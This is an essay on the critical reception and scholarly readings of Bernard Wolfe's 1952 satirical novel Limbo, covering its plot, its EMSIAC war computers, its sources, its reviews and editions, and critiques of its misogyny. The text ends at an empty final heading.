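# Critical Reception and Scholarly Legacy of Bernard Wolfe's "Limbo"

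## The novel: its story, its war computers and its sources

*Limbo* is a satirical science-fiction novel by the American writer Bernard Wolfe (1915–1985). Random House published it in New York in 1952, and a London edition followed in 1953 as *Limbo '90*, after the year in which most of it is set. Wolfe imagined a world war run by two computers, and then a peace movement whose followers have their arms and legs cut off so that they can never fight again. The book runs to more than 400 pages, many of them devoted to arguments about psychoanalysis and cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). Few scholars have written about it, and their readings rely on plot details that sometimes differ between published summaries.

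Wolfe took a psychology degree at Yale in 1935, and in 1937 he worked in Mexico as secretary to Leon Trotsky, the exiled Russian revolutionary. During the Second World War he wrote popular-science articles for magazines. In 1950 he went through psychoanalysis with Edmund Bergler, whose theory of masochism recurs throughout the novel. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Wolfe, Bernard* lists *Limbo* as his only science-fiction novel.

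### The story

The critic Mike Ryder gives the fullest summary of the novel in *EMSIAC Wars* (2020). The hero, Dr Martine, is a neurosurgeon who treats wounded soldiers during World War III. He keeps a notebook full of bitter jokes, which his fellow doctor Helder does not recognise as jokes. It includes an invented conversation with one of their patients, a maimed bomber pilot nicknamed "Babyface" who has killed huge numbers of people. On 19 October 1972 Martine steals a plane and deserts. The computer that directs his side uses a ticker-tape printer on board to order him back, but he smashes the printer and gets away just before a bombing raid on his base.

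Martine lands on an unmapped island. Its people, the Mandunji, perform a crude lobotomy on anyone who shows signs of aggression. Martine takes over the operations, reasoning that a trained surgeon will at least lose fewer patients, and he settles down with a local woman and has a son, Rambo. He also uses the surgery for research. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles writes in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) that he finds certain traits come in pairs: when he cuts out aggression, sexual desire goes too, and creativity disappears along with violence. He concludes that humans are "hyphenated" creatures, creative-destructive and peaceful-aggressive, and that surgery cannot remove one half and leave the other.

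Hayles places the island in the Pacific. Ryder places it in the Indian Ocean, as does Griffin's short reference article, *Limbo by Bernard Wolfe* (2019). Scott Laz's review, *Bernard Wolfe's Limbo* (2012), places it off Madagascar. The Indian Ocean is the safer answer, since Martine's unit is stationed in Africa in the notebook. Griffin also says Martine spends twenty years on the island, while Ryder and Laz say eighteen, which fits the dates 1972 and 1990. None of the critics' interpretations depends on either point.

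In 1990 a party of athletes arrives on what they call a training cruise for the Olympics. All of them have artificial arms and legs, and their clothes carry the letter M. Martine is afraid that they will expose him as a deserter and curious about what has become of the world, so he leaves for home. The war destroyed both coasts of the United States, and the middle is now the Inland Strip. Its rival is the East Union, the remains of the Soviet bloc.

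Both countries live by a creed called Immob, short for immobilization, based on the reasoning that war requires movement, so a man who cannot move cannot make war. Believers become vol-amps, men who have chosen to have one or more limbs amputated, and a man's rank rises with the number he gives up. In one of Wolfe's many puns, "a man with his own legs had no footing". Hayles reports that ambitious executives have all four limbs removed, while janitors settle for one. Women and black people may not have the operation, which leaves them at the bottom.

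Immob soon split over artificial limbs. Men without limbs grew restless lying about all day, and the majority party approved powered replacements that snap into permanent sockets in the stumps. The supporters of these limbs, the Pro-pros, run the government and hold that man has at last mastered the machine by wearing it. Their opponents, the Anti-pros, regard the new limbs as a betrayal of Immob. They lie in baskets, depend on women to look after them, and preach amputation through microphones. The Anti-pros have a point, since a Pro-pro is faster and stronger than any man with natural limbs and so better equipped to fight. The limbs also require columbium, a rare metal, and the two countries have begun to quarrel over it.

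Martine attends lectures on the Immob creed. *Postcards from the Posthuman Solar System* (Bukatman, 1991) quotes one in which the speaker admires the war computers because they are "sheer brain with no irrelevancies, no arms and legs". On this account, the amputee is remaking himself in the computer's image, although Immob's followers blame the machines for the war.

The movement's slogans and its emblem, a man under a steamroller, are familiar to Martine because both come from his own notebook. He had used the steamroller as a metaphor for war, a force that flattens people without asking them. He had then joked, in the manner of Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, that if people were so fond of injury they might skip the fighting and volunteer for their wounds. Helder found the notebook after Martine deserted, took the proposal seriously, published it with his own earnest commentary and became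 president because of it. The M on the athletes' clothes stands for Martine, whom everyone believes dead.

Under Immob the two countries are supposed to settle their rivalry at the Olympics, which the Inland Strip, with its better engineers, has always won. This time the East Union wins every event. At the closing ceremony its leader, Vishinu, claims all the world's columbium as the prize. His athletes then reveal that their artificial arms end in guns, and they open fire on the Inland Strip's officials. Helder counter-attacks at once with weapons he too has been stockpiling.

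As the bombs fall, Martine finds Tom, the son of his first marriage, who has become a limbless Anti-pro. The blasts have mutilated him further, and Martine shoots him. Martine then confronts Helder, with whom he shares a secret. As a student, Helder raped a young nurse, Rosemary, who killed herself afterwards, and Martine gave him an alibi. Babyface, whose real name is Theo, has spent the intervening years as a disciple of Immob. He kills Helder and escapes with Martine to the island. There Rambo calls for an end to the lobotomies and says that people need to learn to understand jokes. In Griffin's summary, Martine concludes that only self-knowledge and force of will can hold the masochistic impulse in check, and that attacking it with a scalpel, on the brain or on the limbs, is the worst masochism of all.

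Another scene has seriously harmed the book's reputation. During his travels Martine rapes Neen, an artist from the East Union, and the narration presents her as enjoying it. Hayles and Ryder both object to the misogyny of the novel as a whole.

### How EMSIAC works and how it fails

Two computers, one on each side, direct World War III, and both are called EMSIAC. Wolfe adapted the name from ENIAC, an American military computer that was shown to the public in 1946. In the notebook passages that Ryder quotes, Martine writes that specialists in games first turned ENIAC into a chess champion. Others moved on from chess to military strategy, and by the mid-1960s they had solved the problem. From then on, each EMSIAC sent orders by ticker tape to every unit on its side, and the soldiers obeyed.

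Martine's desertion starts a chain of events that disables one of the two machines. The surviving EMSIAC then stops, although an ordinary strategist in its position would press on and win. Wolfe explained that each machine was only a chess player, able to handle any situation as long as it faced an opponent with similar "statistical preferences and revulsions". Its designers had built it "to play a two-handed game, not solitaire", and had never provided for the opponent vanishing. The war therefore stops because of a gap in the specification, without anyone having to make peace. Ryder doubts that a war could end this way, though he allows that Wolfe may have intended the absurdity.

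Wolfe wrote less about the machines than about the people who obeyed them. Looking back, Martine decides that everyone he had cared about, himself included, had been "little EMSIACs, little war-makers, little robot brains". He is thinking of his first marriage as much as the army. On this view, the big EMSIAC only combined many small wars into a large one.

In the notebook, Martine goes further and writes that people built the machine because they wanted something to blame. He says EMSIAC has "robbed" man of his decisions and "made" him a slave, putting both verbs in inverted commas because men handed the decisions over themselves. They needed the machine so "that man could go on feeling sorry for himself". He notices the same habit at the operating table, where he expects to serve as Babyface's "personal EMSIAC", because a man in pain wants some living thing to blame.

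Ryder points out that Helder overlooked the inverted commas. Without them, the passage is a plain complaint that machines have enslaved mankind, and it leads easily to Immob's idea that the victims must free themselves from the machine, even if they lose limbs doing so. The inverted commas turn the passage into an accusation against the people making the complaint. Much of the plot depends on this difference, which also explains why Martine, when he finds Helder running a new war, reflects that "Helder had become EMSIAC".

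### Wiener, Bergler and an earlier story

Wolfe listed his reading in an afterword, and Hayles notes that the list includes *Cybernetics* (1948), by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who gave the field its name. When the British edition appeared, The Spectator's *Such People in It* (1953) traced most of the novel's ideas to Wiener and Bergler.

Wolfe took from Wiener the premise that a nervous system and a machine can work on the same principles. According to Hayles, Wiener usually took some behaviour of the body, proposed an electronic or mathematical model that would produce the same behaviour, and then argued that the body might plausibly work as the model did. For example, he explained the tremor that shakes a patient's hand as it reaches for an object as the result of feedback that amplified an error instead of correcting it. Most of his examples concern disorders of movement,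 and Hayles sees Immob as an extension of the same thinking, with war treated as another such disorder. Wiener had also attacked lobotomy in print, which may be part of the reason Wolfe made it so prominent on the island.

Bergler supplied the novel's psychology. His theory of psychic masochism, which psychoanalysts have long since discarded, held that people unconsciously seek their own suffering. The Spectator's reviewer borrowed his description of man as an "injustice-collecting" animal, which is close to Martine's account of EMSIAC as a grievance built to order. Bergler traced this masochism to infancy, when a baby discovers with outrage that its mother is a separate being and that the world is not part of its own body. Hayles connects this to the baskets in which the Anti-pros lie, fed and carried by women, as though they had returned to the time before that discovery. She also finds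 Bergler's ideas about women's sexuality repeated in the novel almost unchanged. Martine's point about blame does not depend on Bergler's theory, since it requires only that people would rather be victims than culprits.

Wolfe (1951) had introduced most of the novel's machinery a year earlier in *Self Portrait*, a story in diary form for the November issue of the magazine *Galaxy*. The diarist, Oliver Parks, is a cyberneticist at Princeton in 1959 who is building artificial legs for Kujack, a soldier maimed by a land mine in Korea. Parks's colleague Len Ellsom works on a secret project and describes it when drunk. His account mixes real names with invented events. In his telling, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out a mathematical theory of games, and Wiener said that the theory made a chess machine feasible. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories then built one, and in 1955 it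 beat the world champion in every game for four hours. Officers from Washington who were watching concluded that modern war was an elaborate form of chess, too complicated for human brains to control. They ordered a machine that would take in reports from every unit on every front and send back orders from moment to moment. Ellsom's friend Steve Lundy calls it Emsiac, from "Strategy Integrator and Computer".

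Ellsom is frightened because he has helped make a brain that can do what his own cannot. Parks sees no difficulty, because he regards the machine as a tool and therefore an extension of whoever built it.

The story also contains the jokes from which the novel grew. Lundy proposes an International Mushroom Day, on which two hostile countries, instead of fighting, drop all their bombs on their strategy machines amid speeches and choral singing, then go home and build new ones. Parks seriously objects that one side might keep a second machine and a second set of bombs in hiding. Something very similar happens at the end of *Limbo*, where both governments have hidden weapons behind a peace ceremony. Ellsom and Kujack offer another scheme, in which the machines would calculate the casualties of the coming war in advance and each country would call for volunteers to fill its quota of dead and wounded.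 They call part of this "voluntary amputeeism" and sum it up as "Marx corrected by Freud". The notebook passage that Laz quotes from the novel has the same phrase and much of the same wording, so Wolfe evidently took the joke from the story.

Wolfe did not carry the story's plot into the novel, as the review blog SFF Remembrance (2025) observes. In the story, security agents arrest Ellsom and Lundy, and Parks, who never sees that anything is funny, is in line for a promotion. In the novel, a man who is just as unable to recognize irony takes the joke seriously and founds a state on it. The artificial limbs also differ. Parks gives up on connecting the legs to Kujack's nerves, which he thinks might take centuries, and settles for push-button legs, while the limbs in *Limbo* are wired into the nervous system, as Hayles notes.

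In his afterword, "Author's Notes and Warnings", Wolfe denied that he was predicting anything. He wrote that anyone who claims to paint a picture of a coming year is dressing up existing material, and that such writing is "satiric (today-centered), not utopic (tomorrow-centered)". He described the book as "a grab bag of ideas" in circulation around 1950. "What 1990 will really look like I haven't the slightest idea," he added. He chose that date because he thought it would take decades for a year like 1950 to be "milked of its implications".

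## From mixed reviews to a cult book: critics and readers, 1952 to today

### The first reviews

Anthony Boucher and J. Francis McComas, the editors of Fantasy & Science Fiction, opened their February 1953 book column with *Limbo* and called it a "pretentious hodgepodge". They thought its theme was "a symbolically interesting idea", but complained that Wolfe had never worked it out in "consistent or convincing details".

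Boucher and McComas had a case, since Immob takes over two countries in under eighteen years based on a joke in a notebook. Laz has since replied that satire exaggerates, and that people already mutilate themselves by choice, with things such as piercings and tattoos. That comparison is limited, because tattoos don't disable anyone. The point about satire is stronger, because Wolfe said in his afterword that he was writing about 1950. Boucher and McComas seem to have judged the book as they would any invented future, by whether its society could work.

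P. Schuyler Miller reviewed *Limbo* for *Astounding Science Fiction* in January 1954, more than a year after publication. He called it a "colossus of a novel" but faulted its "endless talk". The magazine's British edition carried his review that June, according to Author Wars' *Limbo*, an entry in an online index of science-fiction publishing.

The Spectator's reviewer, writing in October 1953, compared Martine to Ulysses and liked best that he "attacks men and machines with words". The reviewer found the puns often bad and the vocabulary strained, "but it all reads well", and thought that in many ways Wolfe had imagined a braver new world than Huxley or Orwell had, because he offered no cure and placed his hope in people recognising their own divided nature. A reviewer in an American literary magazine that year was less enthusiastic, describing the book as a nightmare and "a gigantic castration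 fantasy", and guessed that Wolfe had needed a future setting to bring war and peace together with private aggression, guilt and sex.

Other newspaper verdicts circulate mainly as extracts that publishers picked to sell the book. The bookseller Blackwell's quotes the New York Times, which called the novel "fascinating, disturbing" and predicted that readers might praise or damn it but would hardly forget it. The Saturday Review's critic found it "more satisfying" than *1984* or *Brave New World*. Hachette Australia, part of the group that publishes the current British edition, quotes an undated line from the Observer about "shrewd, and sometimes profound, comments on Western civilisation". The New York Times line could easily come from a mixed review, since it allows that some readers might damn the novel. Still, the general press seems to have liked *Limbo* better than the science-fiction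 critics did.

No review from Kirkus, Time or *Galaxy* has been found. Author Wars' *Bernard Wolfe* lists six reviews from 1953 without naming the magazines, and one may be from *Galaxy*, which had published Wolfe's "Self Portrait". Author Wars also records that Igor B. Maslowski reviewed the novel for the French magazine *Fiction* in 1956, but the text of his review has not been found.

The jacket of the 1961 Penguin edition promoted the book on its cybernetics, describing it as the first science-fiction book "to project the present-day concept of 'cybernetics' to its logical conclusion". That claim is hard to prove or disprove, but the field was only four years old when the novel appeared, so Wolfe had few rivals. Stories about machines that take charge of human affairs were older than *Limbo*, however. In Jack Williamson's *The Humanoids* (1949), robots impose peace on people by enslaving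 them (Brians, in *Nuclear Holocausts*). Boucher and McComas would have disputed the words "logical conclusion", since they complained that Wolfe had an idea and failed to develop it.

Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano*, also appeared in 1952 and also concerned machines that displace people. An unsigned synopsis on the library service OverDrive describes both books as the work of outsiders to science fiction, with "roughly similar receptions". But it cites no reviews, and it also says that science-fiction readers praised *Player Piano* and understood it far better than the general public did. This suggests that the receptions differed, because *Limbo* got its worst reviews from within science fiction. According to Author Wars, Fantasy & Science Fiction revisited three books in its April 1953 issue, including *Player Piano* but not *Limbo*.

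### In and out of print

Publishers have issued the novel in English at least seven times.

| Year | Publisher | Title and format | Pages | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Random House, New York | *Limbo*, hardcover | 438 | $3.50 |
| 1953 | Secker & Warburg, London | *Limbo '90*, hardcover | 438 | 15s. |
| 1961 | Penguin | *Limbo '90*, abridged paperback | 367 | 5s. |
| 1963 | Ace | *Limbo*, paperback | 413 | $0.75 |
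| 1987 | Carroll & Graf | *Limbo*, paperback | 413 | $4.95 |
| 2010 | Westholme | *Limbo*, paperback | 416 | $15.95 |
| 2016 | Gollancz | *Limbo*, paperback | 413 | £9.99 |

Author Wars notes that Penguin stated on the copyright page that its edition was abridged. Page counts don't show how much Penguin cut, because the amount of text on a page varies between paperbacks. The Penguin edition was apparently the only British paperback of the novel for the next fifty-five years, so many British readers must have read the abridged version.

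The Ace paperback is easy to misdate because its copyright page gives only 1952, the year of the original edition. Brians lists it under that year, but Author Wars dates it to 1963 because the last page advertises recent Ace releases, all from 1963.

The Gollancz edition belongs to SF Masterworks, the firm's series of reprinted classics. Goodreads' *Limbo > Editions* lists an ebook under the series name from 15 December 2016, and FictionDB dates the paperback to the same month. SF Masterworks Review (2017), a blog devoted to the series, covered the novel the following July and gave it 7 out of 10, calling it an interesting satire. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Bernard Wolfe Titles* dates the novel's entry into the series to 2019, which is therefore too late.

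Robert Laffont published a French translation of *Limbo* around 1970. Author Wars leaves the exact year uncertain because the printing date in the book is September 1969, but the legal-deposit date is late 1971. A French pocket edition followed in 2001, and Spanish and Italian editions appeared between the 1980s and the early 2000s.

In English, twenty-four years passed between the Ace paperback and the Carroll & Graf edition, and another twenty-three before Westholme reissued the novel. The reissues brought a few new reviews. Author Wars and its companion entries record two from the summer of 1988, by Jeremiah Patrick Reilly in the fanzine *Thrust* and by Vance Anderson in *Science Fiction Eye*. The index lists twenty reviews in all, fourteen of them spread over the years from 1954 to 2017. Westholme put the book in a series of "rediscovered" American writing, as Open Library's *An edition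 of Limbo (1952)* shows, and its synopsis calls *Limbo* "a cult dystopian classic".

### The champions

The British novelist J. G. Ballard did more than anyone to build the book's reputation. He called it "one of the books that encouraged me to write SF", a remark Joshua Glenn quotes in his series on the genre's best novels of 1934 to 1963 (Glenn (2016), in *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (24)*). Ballard also praised Wolfe's "lucid intelligence" and, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, several times named *Limbo* the greatest American science-fiction novel.

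According to the entry, Ballard may have been attracted by Wolfe's understanding of masochism and by the novel's attack on the assumptions of science fiction itself. Writers of the New Wave, the experimental 1960s movement to which Ballard belonged, would attack those assumptions a decade later.

Some evidence supports the second guess. Miller reviewed the novel again in *Analog* in May 1964, soon after the Ace paperback came out. By Brians's account, he reported that Wolfe had meant it as a parody of science-fiction themes and was amazed that people took it seriously. If so, Wolfe had suffered a mild version of Martine's fate. In 1972 Wolfe also attacked science in print, and science fiction as its handmaiden. But the 1952 afterword doesn't quite fit the claim of parody. There he described his target as the present day, and Laz counts A. E. van Vogt's science-fiction novel *The World of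 Null-A* among the influences he acknowledged. Wolfe probably did intend some parody of the genre, but Miller's report came twelve years after the novel appeared and is known here only through Brians.

The 1972 attack appeared in the science-fiction anthology *Again, Dangerous Visions*. Harlan Ellison, an American writer and editor, had persuaded Wolfe to contribute two stories to it. One protested the Vietnam War through the image of a napalmed dog, and the other was about sleep research and extrasensory perception. Wolfe had by then written hardly any science fiction for years, but SFF Remembrance finds Ellison's eagerness easy to understand from "Self Portrait" alone. Ellison promoted Wolfe again in the Los Angeles Times in 1974, with an article headed "Who's Been Keeping This Wolfe from Our Door". He was enthusiastic about Wolfe as a writer overall, but it is less clear what he valued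 in *Limbo*.

In 1977 the scholar David Samuelson hailed *Limbo* as the great American dystopia. The British critic and editor David Pringle included it in *Science Fiction: The 100 Best Novels* (1985) and made the largest claim for it. Laz quotes him calling it a masterpiece, the American counterpart to *Brave New World* and *1984*, and "the most ambitious work of science fiction" to come out of the United States.

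The Encyclopedia calls *Limbo* "perhaps the finest sf novel of ideas" of the 1950s and mentions *Player Piano* as its nearest companion. The entry carries the initials of Pringle and his fellow critic John Clute, so it is not independent of Pringle's own praise, although readers often cite it as a second opinion. The two men also wrote three of the nine works listed for the novel in the Science Fiction Awards Database: Pringle's *100 Best* and *Ultimate Guide to Science Fiction* (1994), and Clute's *Illustrated Encyclopedia* (1995). Other critics included *Limbo* in their guides in 1994, 1996, 2004, 2006 and 2009, so its admirers were a small group but not limited to Pringle and Clute.

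Hachette's page has three more endorsements, but they are anonymous and therefore weak evidence of the novel's standing. One ranks Wolfe among the most remarkable writers of the twentieth century, and another places *Limbo* in a line from Orwell and Huxley to *Catch-22*, Thomas Pynchon and Philip K. Dick.

### Why so few people read it

Laz asked in 2012 why most science-fiction fans had probably never heard of a book so highly praised. He suggested that it was too long and too odd for the market of 1952, when few writers in the genre wrote 400-page novels. He also pointed out that Wolfe wrote only a few more science-fiction stories, so readers who liked *Limbo* had little else of his in the genre to read. Laz found Martine's wordplay and free association exhilarating once he got used to them.

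The comparison with Vonnegut supports this point. Vonnegut also disliked the science-fiction label and insisted that his publisher keep it off *Player Piano*. But he kept writing similar novels, and when he became famous, readers could go back to his first. Wolfe moved on to a novel about Trotsky's assassination, stories for *Playboy* and satires of Hollywood. In 1974 he signed a seven-book contract with a new Los Angeles publisher, but it soon ran into financial trouble, and his publishing career ended there. *Limbo* was out of print for decades at a time, so people who looked for it on Ballard's recommendation must often have been unable to buy it.

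Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, because the novel is easy to get now and readers still struggle with it. Glenn calls it "a tedious, aggravating work of genius". Brians considers it more a philosophical treatise than a novel. Speculiction's *Review of Limbo by Bernard Wolfe* (2025) describes a tour of an imagined world with little plot. The reviewer did not mind that, but found the amount of exposition the biggest difficulty and many of the digressions unnecessary. On the reading site StoryGraph, simone_ebony liked the world-building but complained of rants full of jargon (*A review by simone_ebony*). All of them repeat Miller's objection of 1954.

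Admirers' reasons for valuing the book have changed more. The early reviewers set Wolfe beside Huxley and Orwell, while recent ones tend to praise him as a forerunner. Speculiction finds in the novel a rough version of cyberpunk, the 1980s fiction of people wired into machines, together with Ballard's psychological dystopias and Ken Kesey's *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*. Glenn and Laz both connect it with the New Wave. Being a forerunner is a real merit, but it appeals most to people who already know the later books, and a newcomer still has to get through the lectures. Speculiction makes a better case to a general reader when it argues that Wolfe uses an absurd premise to reach a believable outcome, in which people find a new way to repeat themselves after a nuclear war and a worldwide peace movement.

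Readers have also turned against the hero, Martine. The Spectator's reviewer wanted more men like him in the world, but Glenn finds him unsympathetic, citing the lobotomies and his misogynistic fantasies. Brians calls the whole book "terrifically misogynistic". Laz and Speculiction recommend the book for its ideas and do not discuss the misogyny, but for other readers the misogyny determines how much those ideas are worth.

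The book-tracking site Margins reproduces 562 Goodreads ratings of *Limbo*, which average 3.43 out of 5. About half the raters gave the novel four or five stars, and roughly a fifth gave it one or two. Some raters had mixed feelings. Anna, a Goodreads reviewer, wrote in 2017 that she had expected to give it four or possibly five stars. Two-thirds of the way through, disgusted by the rape scene and the Freudian excuses for Martine's violence towards women, she had decided on two or even one. She settled on three and resented having to compromise.

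## What scholars made of it, 1972 to 1999

### Ambivalence, jokes and the great dystopias

Carolyn Geduld, Wolfe's biographer, published a study of his work, *Bernard Wolfe*, in 1972. According to Ryder, she concentrated on ambivalence, or having opposite feelings about the same thing, and on Wolfe's use of the satirical joke. The novel has many examples of both. Martine ends his wartime notebook with a huge "NO" across the page and his second notebook with an equally emphatic "YES". Hayles points out that Martine's mother's birth name was Noyes, which he splits into "No-yes".

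Geduld's two subjects are closely connected. A satirical proposal has a literal meaning and an intended one that contradicts it, and the reader has to keep both in mind, but Helder sees only the literal one. He seems to make the same mistake when he believes that surgery can leave men with only their peaceful side.

In a 1977 article in the scholarly journal *Extrapolation*, David Samuelson grouped Wolfe's novel with *Brave New World* and *1984* as the century's three great dystopias. Reviewers had made the same comparison when the book was new. It is useful mainly for showing how Wolfe differs from the other two. Huxley and Orwell imagined states that condition or terrorise their citizens, whereas Immob's followers volunteer for surgery and compete to have more of it. Hayles reports the ranking without endorsing it, and adds that some of her students found the novel remarkable mostly for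 its sexism and tendentious argument.

### Cyborgs and the arms race

By 1991, when Bukatman wrote about *Limbo*, critics had a new word, "cyborg," for Wolfe's amputees. It means a being that is part organism and part machine, joined in one system of control. Bukatman discussed the novel straight after Ballard's *Crash* (1973), whose central figure dreams of dying in a head-on collision with Elizabeth Taylor's car. He linked both books to the French writer Georges Bataille, who treated self-mutilation as a kind of sacrifice, an act of madness that breaks down the barrier between a person and the world.

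Bukatman argues mainly that Immob's amputations serve "instrumental, managerial reason", whereas Bataille's examples of sacrifice mark the end of reason. He read the novel as showing that a technocratic society can absorb even the most subversive behaviour and put it to use. The plot supports him, since Helder built a government on a bitter attack on war and made mutilation a qualification for promotion. Bukatman also says that Wolfe derived imagery from Bataille. He gives no evidence that Wolfe had read Bataille, but the comparison doesn't depend on it.

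According to one of Bukatman's notes, the two supercomputers had been moving towards a merger into a single global unit, and the war began when desperate human beings set them against each other. In Ryder's summary, the computers lead the world into war. Bukatman's version fits Martine's accusation better, because it makes people responsible for a war that they afterwards blamed on the machines.

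Bukatman was also tempted to equate Immob's followers with the heroes of cyberpunk, who lie still while their minds travel through computer networks. In both cases, the flow of information replaces physical movement, and people who think they have mastered the machine end up serving it. But he considered Wolfe's alarm out of date. He drew on the theorist Donna Haraway, who had argued that mixing human and machine could be liberating, and wrote that "we are already cyborgs, despite Wolfe's apprehensions". This answers only part of Wolfe's worry. The spread of pacemakers and computers shows that people can live with machines, but Wolfe was at least as worried about people's readiness to obey.

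The British scholar David Seed was more interested in the Cold War. In an article abstract in Science Fiction Studies' *Article Abstracts* (1997), he called *Limbo* an "unjustifiably neglected novel" and compared it with Vonnegut's *Player Piano*. He argued that both novels show cybernetics supplying one substitute after another for human beings, and that these substitutes are dangerous because they hide how divided people are. Immob's followers deceive themselves this way when they give up their limbs for peace and then put on far stronger ones.

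Seed also held that Wolfe deliberately involved Martine in the system he criticises. Ryder's account of the plot supports this, since Martine's surgery sends soldiers back to the fighting and later keeps islanders docile. He therefore hardly fits the Spectator reviewer's description of him as the one sane man in a mad world.

Seed returned to the novel in *American Science Fiction and the Cold War* (1999), in a chapter called "Embodying the Arms Race". The chapter title puns on the plot, in which the two countries compete over artificial arms that turn out to be guns. In a later book, according to its publisher, Seed again argued for recognition of *Limbo*, as a "black comedy of aggression".

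### Does *Limbo* count as cybernetic fiction?

David Porush, the American scholar who named a genre after cybernetics, gave Wolfe no chapter in *The Soft Machine* (1985). The book has chapters on Raymond Roussel, Vonnegut and William Burroughs, Thomas Pynchon, John Barth, Samuel Beckett and Joseph McElroy, and ends with Donald Barthelme. His *The Rise of Cyborg Culture or the Bomb Was a Cyborg* (1994) lists eighteen works in the genre, but not *Limbo*.

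The second omission is odd, because *Limbo* would have suited Porush's argument. He maintained that the atomic bomb was only one product of a larger movement, led by mathematicians such as John von Neumann, to remove chance from descriptions of nature and the human mind. He credited *Player Piano* with recognising this connection early. *Limbo*, published the same year, makes it more directly through its EMSIAC computers. Porush might easily have missed the novel in 1985, two years before the Carroll & Graf reissue, but he had less excuse in 1994.

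In cybernetic fiction, as Porush defines it, the author first adopts the guise of a machine or writes in heavily cybernetic language, as if a story were the output of a device that selects words by rule. The Italian novelist Italo Calvino playfully described the writer as a machine of this kind, sorting through language for new combinations. The author then uses paradox, silence, ambiguous metaphor and self-reference to show how much the machine model leaves out. The disguise is therefore ironic, a way of defending literature against the claim that formal rules can reproduce human expression.

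Porush did not say whether *Limbo* qualifies, so any answer is an inference from his definition. The novel clearly meets the second part. Wolfe mocks the machine model of the mind throughout, and he relies on puns, which a literal-minded reader like Helder cannot process. The first part is a harder fit. Martine's notebooks are plainly the work of an angry, talkative man, not a machine. Immob's lecturers do use cybernetic jargon, such as the "cyber-cyto dialectic" that Bukatman quotes, but Wolfe uses it to make fun of them rather than as a disguise.

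The best case for counting *Limbo* as cybernetic fiction in Porush's sense is what happens to the first notebook. Helder carries it out exactly, as a set of instructions, without understanding it. A text written by a human being thus operates as a program, and the resulting catastrophe shows that meaning does not survive such treatment. That comes close to what Porush had in mind, but it happens within the story, and Wolfe never presents the novel itself as a program. On balance, *Limbo* is better described as a novel about cybernetics.

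### Hayles on the hyphen and the splice

Hayles thought the book itself resembled a machine, or at least a cyborg. Her chapter "From Hyphen to Splice" is the most ambitious reading of the novel. She had published part of the argument in 1993.

*How We Became Posthuman* traces how scientists and writers came to regard information as separate from the matter that carries it, which made it easier to equate people with computers. Hayles calls the resulting view of human beings posthuman. People who hold it see the biological body as an accident of history and consciousness as a minor by-product of evolution. They think of the body as the first prosthesis we learn to use, so replacing a leg only continues a process that began before birth. Most importantly, they see human beings as able to join seamlessly with intelligent machines.

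Hayles contrasts this with the older liberal idea that the individual owns himself and is free because nobody else's will controls him. She argues that Wiener wanted to preserve this idea but his work threatened it, and that Wolfe inherited his anxiety. She adds that for Wolfe this individual was male.

In Hayles's title, "hyphen" means a link between two terms that lets each keep its identity. "Splice" means joining them in one circuit with feedback between them, so that a change in the circuit also changes the mind of the person in it. Hayles takes the hyphen from Martine's theory of human nature and argues that Wolfe wanted to join man and machine, and male and female, with hyphens. But the limbs he invented are splices because they connect to the nervous system.

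The distinction works well for the limbs but less well for Martine's psychology, because his own experiments suggest something closer to a splice. A hyphen implies that each half of a pair keeps its identity, so each should survive the loss of the other. But when Martine cuts out aggression, desire disappears too. He has evidence of a circuit inside the human brain and mistakenly calls it a hyphen.

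Hayles also finds a recurring cycle in the plot. Something that appears whole splits, the characters cut away one part in the hope of making the remainder whole, and the remainder splits again. The islanders, for example, find violence among themselves and try to restore unity with lobotomies, but the arrival of the athletes divides their world into island and mainland. On the mainland, war has already cut the United States down to its middle. The Immob movement then cuts men down to their trunks and divides into Pro-pros and Anti-pros. In her view, the cutting always fails because the people doing it want to recover "a unity that never was".

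She credits Wolfe with understanding this much but argues that he did not face how the pieces go back together. In 1972 Martine could rip out EMSIAC's cables, wreck its control box and fly away, but by 1990 there is no such box. The athletes have permanent sockets in their stumps and guns in their arms, and two economies depend on the limbs and the metal they require. The Pro-pros defend the limbs as removable, but removing them would not remove the sockets or restore the old society. When fighting starts, Martine therefore heads for the capital to confront Helder instead of running away.

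Hayles connects this with an idea from the French theorist Paul Virilio, who argued that after the Second World War armies turned from foreign enemies to their own populations. She considers his thesis overstated but useful for the McCarthy years, when Americans feared they could not tell a loyal citizen from a spy. In *Limbo* the boundary moves further inward, into the body itself, where an athlete's shoulder meets his artificial arm.

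Hayles's contrast between 1972 and 1990 describes the technology persuasively but leaves out the book's ending, in which Martine escapes to the same island for a second time after Helder's death. Wolfe evidently still believed that one man could get out. She has better evidence that the change is irreversible for society than that it has altered any particular mind, since Martine, whose thoughts readers know best, has no artificial limbs.

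### The treatment of women

Hayles calls the novel "frustratingly misogynistic" and supports the charge with a close account of its sexual politics. Under Immob, women take the lead in sex while the men lie still. Women refuse partners wearing artificial limbs, because the limbs can go out of control at moments of tension and smash whatever is nearby. When Neen seduces Martine on these terms, he finds the arrangement obscene, feels that she has unmanned him, and rapes her in revenge.

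The scene follows Bergler's doctrine closely. Bergler taught that a woman's sexual response was normal only if she had a "vaginal" orgasm with the man on top, and Martine sets out to force that response on Neen. He considers every woman he has slept with frigid except his island wife, Ooda. He judges Neen frigid because she is too forward and his first wife, Irene, because she finds him unsatisfying, and never considers that the fault might be his. The novel's theory of infancy also blames women, holding that a mother wounds her son if she withdraws from him and engulfs him if she stays close.

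Wolfe handled the earlier rape differently. Helder took Rosemary to a peace rally, gave a fiery speech there, and afterwards raped her in her apartment. Martine remembers it only in puns and fragments until the new war breaks out, when he recalls it in full. Wolfe treated this rape as a crime and used it to expose the violence of a man who preached peace. He was therefore able to judge what Martine does to Neen.

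Hayles has good reason to attribute Martine's views of women to Wolfe, since they match those of Wolfe's own analyst. A defender could reply that the views are Martine's and that a satirist may let his hero condemn himself, and Seed's view that Wolfe implicates Martine gives this some support. But Wolfe used the plot to show that Martine was wrong about the lobotomies and wrong to believe he could joke about amputation without consequences, and he did nothing comparable with Neen. Hayles finds only small concessions at the end, where Martine allows that women are not entirely monsters, and she notes that the phrase "women's liberation" appears in scornful quotation marks.

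### The drawings, and what Wolfe intended

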